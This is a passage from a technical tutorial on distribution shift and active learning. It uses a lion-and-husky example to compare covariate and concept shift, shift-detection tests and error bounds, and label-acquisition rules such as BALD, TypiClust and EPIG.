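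Moreno-Torres and colleagues also found that researchers used the same terms for different things. Some called any dataset shift "concept drift", while others used it only for changes in the classes. An earlier paper by one of the co-authors had defined covariate shift as a change in p(y|x), which is nearly the reverse of the usual meaning. Their own definition of concept shift requires p(x) to stay fixed, and they considered simultaneous changes in both p(x) and p(y|x) impossible to solve at the time.

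The names still vary. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) groups label shift and concept shift together as "semantic shifts", and other recent papers write "X-shift" and "Y|X-shift". Here, concept shift means any change in p(y|x), whether or not p(x) also changes.

### One event, three descriptions

Whether an event counts as covariate or concept shift depends on which features x contains. The table describes the 1,000 new photographs in three ways.

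| Features recorded | Change in p(x) | Change in p(lion given x) | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | Huskies in deserts rise from 0 to 0.25; lions in deserts fall from 0.5 to 0.25 | None | Covariate |
| Background only | None, since half still show deserts | Falls from 1 to 0.5 for deserts | Concept |
| Animal only | Lions fall from 0.5 to 0.25 | None | Covariate, and also label |

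With only the background recorded, a picture of a desert used to mean a lion and now means a lion or a husky with equal probability. This is a concept shift even by the strict definition of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, because deserts are exactly as common as before. Nothing about the animals, the places or the annotators differs between the rows. (A smooth, invertible change of coordinates could not have this effect, because it leaves p(y|x) alone.)

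Conversely, adding features can turn a concept shift into a covariate shift. David Corfield observes in his chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* that if we count place and time of observation among the inputs, all learning involves covariate shift. If we add the date to each photograph's record, the client's decision to swap the digits becomes a covariate shift too, because a lion photographed after the decision is then a different input from one photographed before it.

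The choice of features also affects any attempt to apportion blame for a fall in accuracy. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits the fall into three terms, using a shared distribution S over inputs that occur in both the old and the new data:

1. the change in loss from moving the inputs from the old distribution to S, with the old labels
2. the change from replacing the old p(y|x) with the new one on S
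3. the change from moving the inputs from S to the new distribution, with the new labels

If we record animal and background, S contains lions in deserts and huskies in snow. Rule B gets both right under old and new labels, so the whole 25-point loss of accuracy falls in the third term, a covariate shift. If we record only the background, S contains everything and the 25 points move to the second term. An engineer who saw the first result would collect pictures of huskies in deserts, while one who saw the second might suspect that the annotators had changed how they label pictures.

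### What the training data never settled

We called the huskies in deserts a covariate shift because we assumed that the labels had always named the animal. Two other histories fit the same 1,000 training pictures. The labels may always have named the background, in which case this would still be a covariate shift, but rule A would be the one that fails. Or the annotators may have labeled the training pictures by animal and switched to labeling by background last week, which would be a concept shift.

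All three histories have the same training labels and the same unlabelled new pictures. A label for one husky in a desert distinguishes the first history from the other two, but no label can distinguish the second from the third, because they differ only in what the annotators would once have said about pictures they never saw. The classifier doesn't need that distinction, since the right answers from now on are the same in both.

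Covariate shift and concept shift are changes in the world between two distributions, whereas concept ambiguity is what the training data and the set of hypotheses leave undetermined, so it is neither kind of shift. It is already present when training ends, and it does no harm while the source keeps producing lions in deserts and huskies in snow. A covariate shift can introduce pictures on which the hypotheses disagree, but it can also introduce pictures on which they all agree, such as the infrared lion under rules A and B.

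The third history runs into a mathematical difficulty that Chen and Xia (2026) treat in general in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. A joint distribution determines p(y|x) only where inputs occur. Where the old data have no inputs, the old p(y|x) can be anything, so its average difference from the new p(y|x) can also be arbitrary. The old data contain no huskies in deserts, so the change in how they are labelled is undefined.

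Chen and Xia propose a definition that avoids this. They pair old inputs with new ones using optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way of turning one distribution into another, and then compare the labels within each pair:

concept shift = average over pairs (x_old, x_new) of the distance between p_old(y|x_old) and p_new(y|x_new)

A small entropy term makes the pairing unique. If we ignore that term, the optimal plan for our photographs leaves three-quarters of the pictures unchanged and turns the remaining quarter from lions in deserts into huskies in deserts. Each of these pairs has an old picture labelled 1 and a new one labelled 0, so the concept shift is 0.25. If the labels name the background instead, the concept shift is 0.

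The new quantity is an improvement because it is well defined and a user can estimate it from labelled samples. But it equals 0.25 even in the history where the annotators never changed their minds, because it counts the difference between a lion and a husky as a change in the concept. It is therefore not evidence that the labelling rule has changed.

### Importance weighting and its blind spot

The usual correction for covariate shift is to give each training example the weight

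w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Multiplying the loss by w(x) and averaging over the old data gives the average loss on the new data, because p_old cancels:

∫ loss(x) · [p_new(x) / p_old(x)] · p_old(x) dx = ∫ loss(x) · p_new(x) dx

This requires p(y|x) to stay the same, and p_old(x) to be positive wherever p_new(x) is.

For example, suppose the training set had included ten huskies in deserts, along with 500 lions in deserts and 490 huskies in snow. For the new site, each lion gets a weight of 0.5, each husky in snow 1.02, and each husky in a desert 0.25/0.01 = 25. Rule B is wrong on 1% of the training pictures, but its weighted error is 10 × 25/1,000 = 25%, which matches its error rate at the new site. However, the estimate depends heavily on those ten pictures. One wrong label among them moves it by 2.5 percentage points, and the effective sample size, by the standard formula (Σw)²/Σw², is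 about 145 pictures instead of 1,000.

The actual training set has no huskies in deserts, which make up 25% of the new pictures. The lions get a weight of 0.5 and the huskies in snow a weight of 1. Both rules then have a weighted error of zero, although rule B will be wrong on that 25%. The only sign of the problem is that the weights average 0.75 instead of 1, and many programs remove this sign by rescaling the weights to average 1.

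Users seldom know the two densities. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* notes that estimating them separately and then dividing tends to work badly, so it estimates the ratio directly. A simple way to do this is to train a classifier to tell equal numbers of old and new inputs apart. If the classifier gives an input probability c of being new, the ratio is c/(1 − c). For a husky in a desert, c should be 1, so the ratio is infinite.

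Tian's *Lecture 3* (2024) credits Shimodaira's paper with the argument that a good enough model doesn't need weights. If the set of hypotheses contains the correct p(y|x), that hypothesis has the lowest expected log loss at every input, and therefore under every input distribution. Weighting matters when all the available hypotheses are wrong, because training then trades errors at some inputs against errors at others. The argument is sound, but it shows only that the correct hypothesis is among the best on the training data. In our set, rules A and B both have the lowest possible training loss.

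### Measuring shift by how much hypotheses disagree

If what matters is whether a shift can hurt the classifier, we can measure it using the hypotheses themselves. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, define the distance between two input distributions as

d = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of |P_old(h ≠ h′) − P_new(h ≠ h′)|

They call it the HΔH-divergence, where HΔH is the collection of all disagreement regions between pairs of hypotheses. It ranges from 0 to 2 and does not involve labels. If H contains only rules A and B, which disagree on none of the old pictures and a quarter of the new ones, then d = 0.5.

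The distance gives a bound on the error at the new site. Let h* be the hypothesis with the lowest combined error on old and new data, and let λ be that combined error. Wherever h is wrong on a new input, either h* is wrong too or h differs from h*. Hence

err_new(h) ≤ err_new(h*) + P_new(h ≠ h*)

Moving from new to old inputs changes the last term by at most d/2, and on old inputs h and h* can differ only where at least one of them is wrong. This gives

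err_new(h) ≤ err_old(h) + d/2 + λ

plus a term for sampling error when the user estimates these quantities from finite data.

If the labels name the animal, h* is rule A and λ is 0. The bound for rule B is 0 + 0.25 + 0, which equals its true error. The bound for rule A is also 0.25, although its true error is 0. This is reasonable because we can't tell which rule is correct without new labels.

Now suppose the client also swaps the digits. The distance d stays at 0.5, but rule A is now wrong on every new picture and rule B on three-quarters of them, so λ rises to 0.75. In this bound, λ captures the damage from a concept shift. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) notes that one generally cannot estimate λ without labels from the new data, so a small d alone does not guarantee safety.

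A simpler distance is the largest difference in probability over all possible sets of inputs. After a switch to an infrared camera, it would be at its maximum because no old picture looks like any new one, whereas d is 0 as long as A and B are the only hypotheses. Ben-David and colleagues also point out that finite samples are not enough to estimate the simpler distance accurately for arbitrary distributions, but they are enough to estimate d if H is reasonably limited.

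Their distance considers every pair of hypotheses in H, however badly they fit the training data, which is a weakness for our purposes. For example, "always answer 0" and "answer 1 if the picture is infrared" both get all 500 training lions wrong. They agree on every old picture and disagree on every infrared one, so adding them to H raises d to its maximum of 2.

Stavropoulos suggests a measure that removes this problem by subtracting each hypothesis's training error:

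max over f in H of [P_new(h ≠ f) − err_old(f)]

A hypothesis f now counts against h only if it disagrees with h on new inputs more often than it was wrong on old ones. Suppose half the infrared pictures show lions in deserts and half show huskies in snow. The two bad rules each disagree with rule A on half of these pictures and had a training error of one half, so each contributes 0. This works much like the well-fitting set, but with a penalty that grows with training error instead of a fixed tolerance. The measure plus λ is an upper bound on h's error on the new inputs.

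For the huskies in deserts, the measure is 0.25 for either rule. It falls to 0.125 for a classifier that chooses between A and B by coin toss on each contested picture, which would be wrong on an eighth of the new pictures whichever rule is correct. That is not a good classifier, but it is the safest one available without another label.

### Checking a deployment set

A user with old labelled data and a batch of new pictures can begin with a two-sample test of whether the two sets of inputs could have come from the same distribution. In one version, the user trains a classifier on half the data to tell old inputs from new ones, then tests it on the other half. Accuracy clearly above chance means p(x) has changed.

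Testing one feature at a time is quicker, but it misses new combinations of features. If all four pairs of animal and background were equally common at the new site, neither feature would show a change on its own. A classifier that used both features could tell old pictures from new ones with 75% accuracy by labelling the two unfamiliar pairs new and everything else old. On 200 held-out pictures, that is about seven standard deviations above chance.

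With enough data, a two-sample test will also detect a trivial change in brightness. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, therefore test for changes that might affect the classifier's answers. Their method, the Detectron, works as follows:

1. Take the deployed classifier f and a small batch of new, unlabelled inputs.
2. Train another classifier g to fit the old labels while disagreeing with f on the batch. With N inputs in the batch, each disagreement earns a reward of 1/(N + 1), so that disagreeing on all of them is worth less than one training example.
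3. Remove the inputs on which g disagrees, and train another classifier on the rest. Repeat up to five times, and record the share of the batch on which any of them disagreed with f.
4. Do the same for 100 batches of held-out old inputs, to learn what share to expect without a shift.
5. Report a harmful shift if the new share exceeds 95% of the old ones.

Suppose f is rule B and a batch of 20 new pictures includes five huskies in deserts. Training g can produce rule A, which fits every old label and disagrees with f on those five pictures, a share of 0.25 of the batch. On held-out pictures of the two old kinds, g can disagree with f only by fitting the old labels less well, so the shares of disagreement should be close to zero.

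The test's advantage over other methods was largest with very small batches. With ten tissue images from hospitals outside the training data, it detected the shift 97% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate, against 42% for the best alternative. With ten heart patients from other health systems, a variant that uses entropy detected the shift 45% of the time, against 15%. With 50 patients, a plain classifier test nearly matched it, at 98% against 100%.

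"Harmful" is too strong a word for a positive result. If f were rule A, and correct, training would produce rule B and the test would raise the same alarm. A positive result shows that hypotheses that fit the old data could disagree about the new data, so the test is close to one for concept ambiguity on a whole batch. The alarm might also come from a flexible network learning to reverse its answers on infrared pictures, the shortcut that can defeat D-BAT. It therefore makes sense to look at the disputed pictures and their density scores before deciding what the alarm means.

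To turn disagreement into an estimate of damage, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, fix the deployed classifier h and train a critic h′ to maximise

Δ(h, h′) = P_new(h ≠ h′) − P_old(h ≠ h′)

If the critic were the true labelling rule, the error on new data would be exactly the old error plus Δ. They assume that the truth is no worse for h than the critic they find. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

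err_new(h) ≤ err_old(h) + Δ(h, h′) + √[(n_old + 4n_new) log(1/δ) / (2 n_old n_new)]

where the first two terms on the right come from samples. For rule B with rule A as its critic, Δ is 0.25. With 1,000 pictures from each source and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.107, so the error is at most 36%.

This requires a search over single hypotheses, whereas the distance of Ben-David and colleagues requires a search over all pairs. Rosenfeld and Garg tested it on 11 image datasets. For networks with ordinary features, the version that uses the networks' output scores gave a valid bound for 99% of shifts. Four existing accuracy estimators were closer to the true error on average, but their error estimates were at least as high as the true error in only 12% to 30% of cases.

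Rosenfeld and Garg note that the assumption is equivalent to the conclusion apart from sampling error, so confidence in the bound has to come from experiments like these. The assumption also fails predictably with domain-adversarial training, which shapes a network's features so that old and new inputs look alike. For networks trained this way, the same version of the bound was valid for only 75% of shifts.

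In the table of descriptions, old and new pictures become indistinguishable if the network keeps the background and discards the animal. A critic given only those features can't find rule A, so Δ is 0 and the bound includes only sampling error, even though rule B is wrong on a quarter of the pictures.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that, with more than two classes, training with either paper's loss can produce the wrong critic even with unlimited data. For example, with ten classes, the critic should disagree with h on an input that is five times as common in the new data as in the old. But the loss of Ginsberg and colleagues is lowest when the critic gives h's answer a probability of 1/6 and each of the other nine classes about 0.09, so the critic's top answer is still h's.

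Marchant and colleagues replace the disagreement loss with −log(1 − p), where p is the critic's probability for h's answer, and state that this solves the problem for any number of classes. That seems too strong, because in the same example the new loss is also lowest at p = 1/6 and doesn't depend on how the critic divides the remaining 5/6, so the even division is still one of its best solutions. But the new loss does allow the critic to put the 5/6 on one class and disagree. In practice, critics trained with the new loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. In the Detectron, with heart disease graded in five levels, the new loss raised the AUROC for batches of ten patients from 0.82 to 0.91. With two classes, the two losses are the same.

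None of these tests can detect a concept shift, because they don't use labels for the new inputs. Detecting one requires labelling a random sample of the new inputs and comparing those labels with old labels for similar inputs. If the client now wants 5% of ordinary lion pictures labelled 0, a random sample of 59 such pictures has a 95% chance of including at least one labelled 0. The comparison only works for kinds of picture that occur in both the old and new data. Labels for huskies in deserts show which rule is right now, but not whether it has changed, because there are no old labels to compare them with.

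Some procedures skip this and treat concept shift as whatever is left over. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), written for lenders whose credit scores no longer separate good borrowers from bad, checks first for a change in the mix of customers and then for covariate shift. It attributes the rest of the decline to model degradation consistent with concept drift. This is risky if the covariate check relies on importance weighting, which the paper describes as the standard approach. In our example, weighting predicts no loss of accuracy, so the procedure would attribute the whole 25-point loss to a change in p(y|x) that did not happen.

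An average can also hide errors that are concentrated in one group. Rule B's 25% error comes from getting every case wrong in one group and none wrong in the others. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a change in performance into the parts due to covariate shift and outcome (concept) shift, then searches for subgroups with large losses. An expert sets the minimum subgroup size and loss severity beforehand.

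### Which shifts dominate in practice

Which shift is more common seems to depend on the kind of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) says that covariate shift is common in computer vision because people label pictures consistently, while concept shift is common in tables because tables leave out relevant variables.

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence for tabular data. Using their WhyShift benchmark, they compared 86,000 model configurations on natural shifts in five tabular datasets, such as moves from one place or period to another. Performance fell significantly in 169 pairs of old and new data, and in 80% of those pairs the fall came mainly from a change in p(y|x). Good performance on the old data predicted good performance on the new data only when covariate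 shift dominated. The 80% figure is specific to these datasets and the features they record, but it is a strong reason not to assume that p(y|x) is stable.

A smaller set of results suggests a mixture of covariate and concept shift. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) classifies four of eight business tasks as mainly covariate shift and four as covariate plus concept shift. The evidence for concept shift is weak, since none of the listed statistics measures p(y|x). The four tasks classified as having both kinds of shift are those on which accuracy rose by more than seven points, and the paper notes that accuracy can rise because common classes have become more common.

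*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) changed image training data in controlled ways and measured accuracy on an unchanged test set. Altering the class frequencies lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average. Adding moderate noise to the images lowered it by about 2 points, and slightly stronger noise caused severe and erratic failures. There is no common scale for comparing a change in class frequencies with an amount of noise, so these results don't show that label shift is harmless in general.

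The missing-variable explanation fits the row of our table that records only the background, so adding a column for the animal would turn the concept shift back into a covariate shift. The 2024 paper on tables tries something similar, using a language model to encode each row together with written information about the place it comes from. The new column alone would not make the classifier use the animal, because it would match the background in every row of the training data.

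## Choosing which inputs to label

One label for a husky in a desert shows whether rule A or rule B is right, but somebody has to find such a picture first. Unlabelled pictures are usually cheap, but labelling them takes money and people's time. A user with 100,000 photographs and a budget for 100 labels has to choose which 100 photographs to label.

Active learning studies how to choose which inputs to label. The user usually starts with a few labelled inputs and a large unlabelled pool, then repeatedly trains on the labels so far, scores the pool with an acquisition rule, and gets labels for the highest-scoring inputs. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes two intuitions behind such rules. One is to pick inputs whose labels will shrink the set of candidate hypotheses as fast as possible. The other is to exploit clusters in the unlabelled inputs, because one label may be enough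 for a whole cluster if its members share that label. These intuitions make disagreement and density competing criteria for choosing inputs when labels are limited. Using disagreement requires hypotheses to compare, while using density requires a representation of the inputs and some notion of density.

### Shrinking the set of hypotheses

The best case for this approach is a threshold on a line. Suppose each input is a number and the correct answer is 1 above some unknown point. With random labels, a learner needs about 1/ε of them to bring its error down to ε. If it requests the label of the median input first, then of the middle input in whichever half still contains the threshold, and so on, it needs only log₂(1/ε). For an error of one in a million, that is 20 labels instead of a million.

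Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed a more general method, which Dasgupta calls CAL. The learner looks at inputs one at a time and requests a label only if the hypotheses that fit every label so far disagree about the input. This is the disagreement signal with a threshold of zero. After our 1,000 training pictures, with only rules A and B under consideration, CAL would skip every ordinary photograph and request a label for the first husky in a desert or lion in snow.

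A later version tolerates some error, so that noisy labels don't eliminate every hypothesis. In a simulation with two overlapping classes, it used labels for fewer than 70 of the 500 inputs. But it had no advantage over ordinary labelling until the error fell to about 8%, and the best possible error was 5%. The simulation also set the tolerance using knowledge of the best hypothesis, which real users don't have.

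Many practical rules keep only one trained model and request labels for inputs near its boundary. Dasgupta shows how this can permanently miss a better model. Four groups of inputs lie along a line and make up 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. The first group's labels are all 0, the second's are all 1, the third's change from 0 to 1 halfway along, and the fourth's are all 1. A few random labels will probably all come from the two big groups, so the first threshold falls between them, in the third group. The learner then requests labels only from the third group and never from the second, because its one model is confident there. It ends up with an error of 5%, although a threshold between the first two groups would have an error of only 2.5%. CAL's successor avoids this because some of the thresholds it has not ruled out disagree about the second group.

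### Uncertainty, votes and mutual information

Uncertainty sampling uses one model to pick the input with the least certain prediction. Lewis and Gale introduced it for pools of unlabelled inputs in 1994. The measure of certainty can be the probability of the top answer, the gap between the top two probabilities (margin sampling), or entropy. With two classes, all three select the input whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5.

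However, a husky in a desert, on which rules A and B conflict, has the same entropy as a picture too blurred to identify. In a pool with 50 such blurred pictures and ten huskies in deserts, an entropy rule that breaks ties at random will pick four or five blurred pictures to label, on average, before it picks a husky. The labels for those blurred pictures are random guesses, so they don't help to choose between A and B.

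Query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992, draws several hypotheses from those that fit the labels, lets them vote on each input, and selects the input with the most even vote for labeling. This finds inputs the hypotheses disagree on, such as the huskies, but it ignores how confident each hypothesis is. Two hypotheses that give a label probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 count as being as divided as two that give it 0.99 and 0.01.

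Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, start instead from what a label is for. They choose the input x whose answer y is expected to reduce uncertainty about the correct hypothesis the most:

H(Θ) − E[H(Θ | y, x)]

Calculating this directly would require updating the learner's beliefs for every candidate input and every possible answer. But the quantity is the mutual information between the answer and the hypothesis, so it equals h(p̄) − Σ qᵢh(pᵢ), which uses only the hypotheses' current predictions. Choosing inputs by this score is called Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). The blurred picture scores 0 bits and the husky in the desert scores 1. The pair of predictions 0.51 and 0.49 scores 0.0003 bits, and the pair 0.99 and 0.01 scores 0.92.

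Houlsby and colleagues built an artificial dataset with a block of noisy inputs on the boundary between the classes. Entropy and query by committee both did poorly there, as the theory predicts. Entropy did as well as BALD on many real datasets, which they took as a sign that those datasets contain little noise. On average across the classification datasets, every other method needed more labels than BALD to come close to the accuracy of a model trained on the whole pool.

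In 2017, Sharma and Bilgic drew a different distinction, between strong evidence for both answers and little evidence for either. They mostly used naive Bayes, a classifier that multiplies together the evidence from each feature. After the usual smoothing, which adds one to each count, "lion" is 501 times as common in our training set among pictures labelled 1 as among those labelled 0, and so is "desert". For a husky in a desert, the animal gives evidence of 501 to 1 for answer 0, and the background gives evidence of 501 to 1 for answer 1. These cancel, so the prediction is 0.5. A picture with no recognisable features also gets 0.5, but the evidence on each side is only 1.

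The conflicting-evidence rule takes the most uncertain inputs, say ten, and picks the one with the largest product of evidence for the two answers, which is 251,001 for the husky and 1 for the unrecognisable picture. On seven of eight datasets, this rule gave a higher AUROC than plain uncertainty sampling, and choosing insufficient evidence gave a lower one. On a table of Californian house prices, the conflicting-evidence rule reached an AUROC of 0.80 after 59 labels, while plain uncertainty sampling took 199 and the insufficient-evidence rule hadn't reached it after 500. The conflicting-evidence rule doesn't use input density or disagreement among hypotheses directly, but inputs with conflicting evidence tended to have lower density under the labelled data, and the model's predictions for them varied more.

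Researchers have since applied the distinction to other models. *Multifaceted Uncertainty Estimation for Label-Efficient Deep Learning* separates "vacuity" (too little evidence) from "dissonance" (strong evidence in conflict) in deep networks, and adjusts the balance between them as labels come in. Hoarau (2023) separates "discord" from "non-specificity" (imprecision), and also allows for uncertainty in the labels. Neither assumes that inputs with conflicting evidence are always the better ones to label. This seems sensible, because a learner with very few labels can also learn a lot from inputs it has no evidence about.

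### Typical inputs and uncovered inputs

Rules based on the inputs alone can conflict, because some favor typical inputs and others favor uncovered ones. An input is typical if it has high density under the pool, and uncovered if it is far from every labelled input. Pictures in a large group that nobody has labelled are both, but an infrared photograph in a pool of ordinary ones is uncovered and not typical.

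Density weighting favours typical inputs. Settles and Craven (2008) multiply an input's uncertainty by its average similarity to the other N inputs in the pool:

score(x) = uncertainty(x) × (1/N) Σ similarity(x, xⱼ)

Multiplying an input's uncertainty by its average similarity to the pool keeps the learner from using labels on outliers, but the effect on the husky in the desert depends on how we measure similarity. In a pool of 495 lions in deserts, 495 huskies in snow and ten huskies in deserts, suppose similarity is the share of features that match, counting animal and background. A husky in a desert then half-matches all 990 lions in deserts and huskies in snow, so its average similarity is 0.505, slightly more than a lion's 0.5. If only an exact match of animal and background counts, the husky's average is 0.01 and the lion's is 0.495. A lion with just 0.03 bits of remaining uncertainty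 would then outrank a husky in a desert with one bit.

Core-set selection, which Sener and Savarese proposed in 2018, tries to choose inputs to label so that no input in the pool is far from a labelled one. The simple version repeatedly picks the pool input farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour. In effect, it uses a novelty score as its acquisition rule, with the labelled inputs as the reference collection.

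TypiClust combines the two. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, define an input's typicality as one divided by its average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours. To choose B new labels, their method does the following:

1. Train a network on the unlabelled pool, without labels, to get a representation.
2. Divide the inputs into as many clusters as there are existing labels plus B, so that at least B clusters contain no labelled input.
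3. From each of the B largest such clusters, pick the most typical input.

The clustering matters because the most typical inputs tend to be near-copies of each other. Dropping the clustering lowered accuracy, and so did keeping it but picking a random member of each cluster.

The next table applies four rules to a small pool containing an ordinary lion, a blurred picture of a common kind, a husky in a desert and an infrared lion. In this example, A and B are the only hypotheses, and the infrared picture is the farthest from the labelled ones.

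| Acquisition rule | What it scores | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Uncertainty of the averaged prediction | Blurred picture or husky in desert (tied) |
| BALD | Disagreement among hypotheses | Husky in desert |
| Typicality | Density under the pool | Ordinary lion |
| Core-set | Distance from labelled inputs | Infrared lion |

The core-set choice is reasonable if the infrared camera will supply pictures from now on, but the label will not rule out either A or B.

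### Ten huskies in a pool of a thousand

Suppose the user already has the 1,000 training labels and can afford ten more, and that the pool is the one with 990 ordinary pictures and ten huskies in deserts. If the user picks ten at random, the chance of including at least one husky in a desert is

1 − (990/1000)(989/999) … (981/991) ≈ 9.6%

The user would need 258 random labels for a 95% chance of including at least one picture that decides between rules A and B. Selecting pictures by disagreement between A and B finds one immediately, and its label is worth 1 bit by the formula for the value of an observation. The user doesn't have to think of the two rules beforehand, because methods such as ACE can look for a contrasting pair on the unlabelled pool.

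When plain BALD selects a batch of ten pictures, it scores each one separately, so all ten huskies tie for the highest score and the user provides ten labels to answer one question. It is better to request one label, retrain, and score the pool again.

A rule that picks cluster centres may miss all ten huskies. Suppose the pictures are at (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), as in the regression example, and are divided by k-means, which minimises the total squared distance from pictures to their cluster's centre. With two clusters, the huskies join one of the big groups. Giving them a third cluster would reduce the total by about 39. But the lions also differ from one another, for instance in pose. If such a feature is normally distributed among the 495 lions with standard deviation s, splitting them in two along it reduces the total by about 315s². When s is above 0.35, this reduction is larger,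 so k-means splits the lions instead. With several such features, k-means could use all ten clusters to divide the ordinary pictures. Even if the huskies get their own cluster, TypiClust will pick from it late, because it starts with the largest clusters.

Dasgupta warns that clusters may not match labels at all. In one test, dividing 10,000 handwritten digits into 50 clusters and giving each cluster its most common label would have mislabelled 12% of the digits. The algorithm in that test labels random members of a cluster instead of its centre, so a small group has some chance of being sampled. It also splits clusters whose labels turn out to be mixed.

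### When there are too few labels

Disagreement is a poor guide at the start, when too many hypotheses still fit. Suppose each picture has 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, such as whether the animal faces left, each present at random in half the pictures. After four labels, about 125 of these features match the labels perfectly by accident (counting those that match in reverse). Each is a rule in the well-fitting set and divides the pool at random. Almost every picture therefore gets a nearly even vote, and the two votes from A and B make no visible difference. After ten labels about two accidental rules remain, and after 20 there are almost certainly none. Any picture is suitable for eliminating these rules, so the learner loses little by labelling at random until they are gone.

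Hacohen and colleagues argue that early on, learners should do the opposite of uncertainty sampling. In their simplest model, 80% of inputs are easy to learn and 20% are hard. After m₁ easy labels and m₂ hard ones, the error is

0.8e^(−m₁) + 0.2e^(−0.1m₂)

The first easy label reduces the error far faster than the first hard one, because the easy region is larger and the learner needs fewer examples there. Later, the easy region has little error left to remove. If the labels so far are split 80 to 20 between easy and hard, the best choice switches from easy to hard after about 4.7 labels. That number is specific to this model, but Hacohen and colleagues proved that a switch occurs for a broad class of error curves.

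Their experiments support this. On CIFAR-10, a method that also learns from unlabelled pictures reached 93.2% accuracy with ten labels chosen by TypiClust, 39.4 points more than with ten random labels. When networks trained only on labelled pictures, with one to five new labels per class in each round, every other rule, including BALD, core-set selection and the common uncertainty rules, did about as well as random choice or worse.

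Bad uncertainty estimates are not the whole explanation. The researchers trained a network on all of CIFAR-10's labels, which should make its margins far more reliable, and used those margins to pick pictures for a new network with only a few labels. Choosing the most uncertain pictures this way did even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling. Confusing pictures seem to be poor training data for a network with few labels, even when they are selected using reliable uncertainty estimates.

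Labeling only typical pictures won't resolve concept ambiguity. Ten typical lions and huskies would teach a network to sort the ordinary pictures but leave A and B tied, so at some point the user has to switch to a different selection rule. Houlsby and colleagues noticed that BALD sometimes did badly on its first few labels, and they suggest picking those at random. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes testing which kind of rule suits a given problem and labeling budget. It also reports that picking the least typical member of each cluster, the reverse of TypiClust, beats random choice once labels are plentiful.

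### Combining the two approaches

BADGE, a 2020 method by Ash and colleagues, is a common hybrid. *To Label or Not to Label* (2025) describes it as clustering in gradient space. For each input in the pool, BADGE treats the network's own answer as the correct label and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights. With two classes, if the network gives its answer probability c and the input has features z, the gradient's length is (1 − c)‖z‖, so confident predictions have gradients near zero. BADGE then picks inputs at random, favouring those whose gradients are far from those already picked, so a batch is unlikely to consist of ten near-identical huskies. Its weakness is relying on a single network. If that network follows rule B and is 99% sure about the husky in the desert, the husky's gradient is only a fiftieth as long as it would be at 50%.

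In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) criticize BALD for ignoring which inputs the model will have to handle. Under a Gaussian process prior with an RBF kernel, hypotheses disagree more the farther an input is from the training data, so BALD selects the most remote inputs in the pool, which are more unusual in larger pools. With a pool of 100,000 inputs, BALD did much worse than random selection, even though the pool and the test data came from the same distribution.

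Their alternative, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), uses a target distribution p*, which describes the inputs the user cares about. It measures how much the label y of a candidate x is expected to reveal about the answer y* for a random target x*:

EPIG(x) = average over x* from p* of I(y; y* | x, x*)

Suppose rules A, B and the earlier rule about tawny animals are equally likely. The tawny rule disagrees with the other two on the infrared lion, and rule B disagrees with the other two on the husky in the desert, so BALD gives each picture a score of 0.92 bits. Now suppose the target is the new site from the section on shift, where a quarter of the pictures are huskies in deserts and none are infrared.

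| Candidate | BALD | Information about a husky in a desert | EPIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky in desert | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| Lion in desert, infrared | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

EPIG is higher for the husky. If the site produced no contested pictures, EPIG would rightly be zero for both, because the user would never need to know which rule is correct.

In one of the paper's experiments, the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG had its largest lead over BALD in this experiment, and it also beat entropy and BADGE in the handwritten-digit experiments. Bickford Smith and colleagues considered discarding low-density inputs before running BALD but decided against it as a general solution, because an input can have low density under the target distribution and still share the features that make its label useful.

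Users who can't sample from the target distribution can sample from the pool instead, which worked nearly as well in the digit experiments. This is less safe when the contested pictures are rare. A sample of 100 pictures from our pool has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no husky in a desert, and every estimated score would then be zero.

*When, Where, How* (2026) applies EPIG to foundation models for tables, which take labelled rows as input and make predictions without further training. The method tries each possible label for a candidate and checks how the target predictions change. The score is zero exactly when no possible label would change them. Because the method weights each label by the probability the model assigns it, a model certain of rule B would give the husky's true label no weight, and the score would again be zero.

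### Pretrained models and ambiguous tasks

In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tested active learning on almost exactly the lion and husky problem. They use the term "task ambiguity" for training data that fit several behaviours, and cite Taylor and colleagues on inductive ambiguity.

Their main dataset, Waterbirds, shows landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pool but only half of the test set. The researchers started with 40 labels and an image network pretrained on a large, general image collection. They then added 320 labels, five at a time, choosing the pictures on which the network was least confident. They ran similar tests on three other datasets, with different numbers of labels.

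| Dataset | Gain in accuracy over random labels | Random labels needed per chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11 points | 5 |
| Wildlife cameras | 9 points | 1.8 |
| People near trees or buildings | 2 points | 1.6 |
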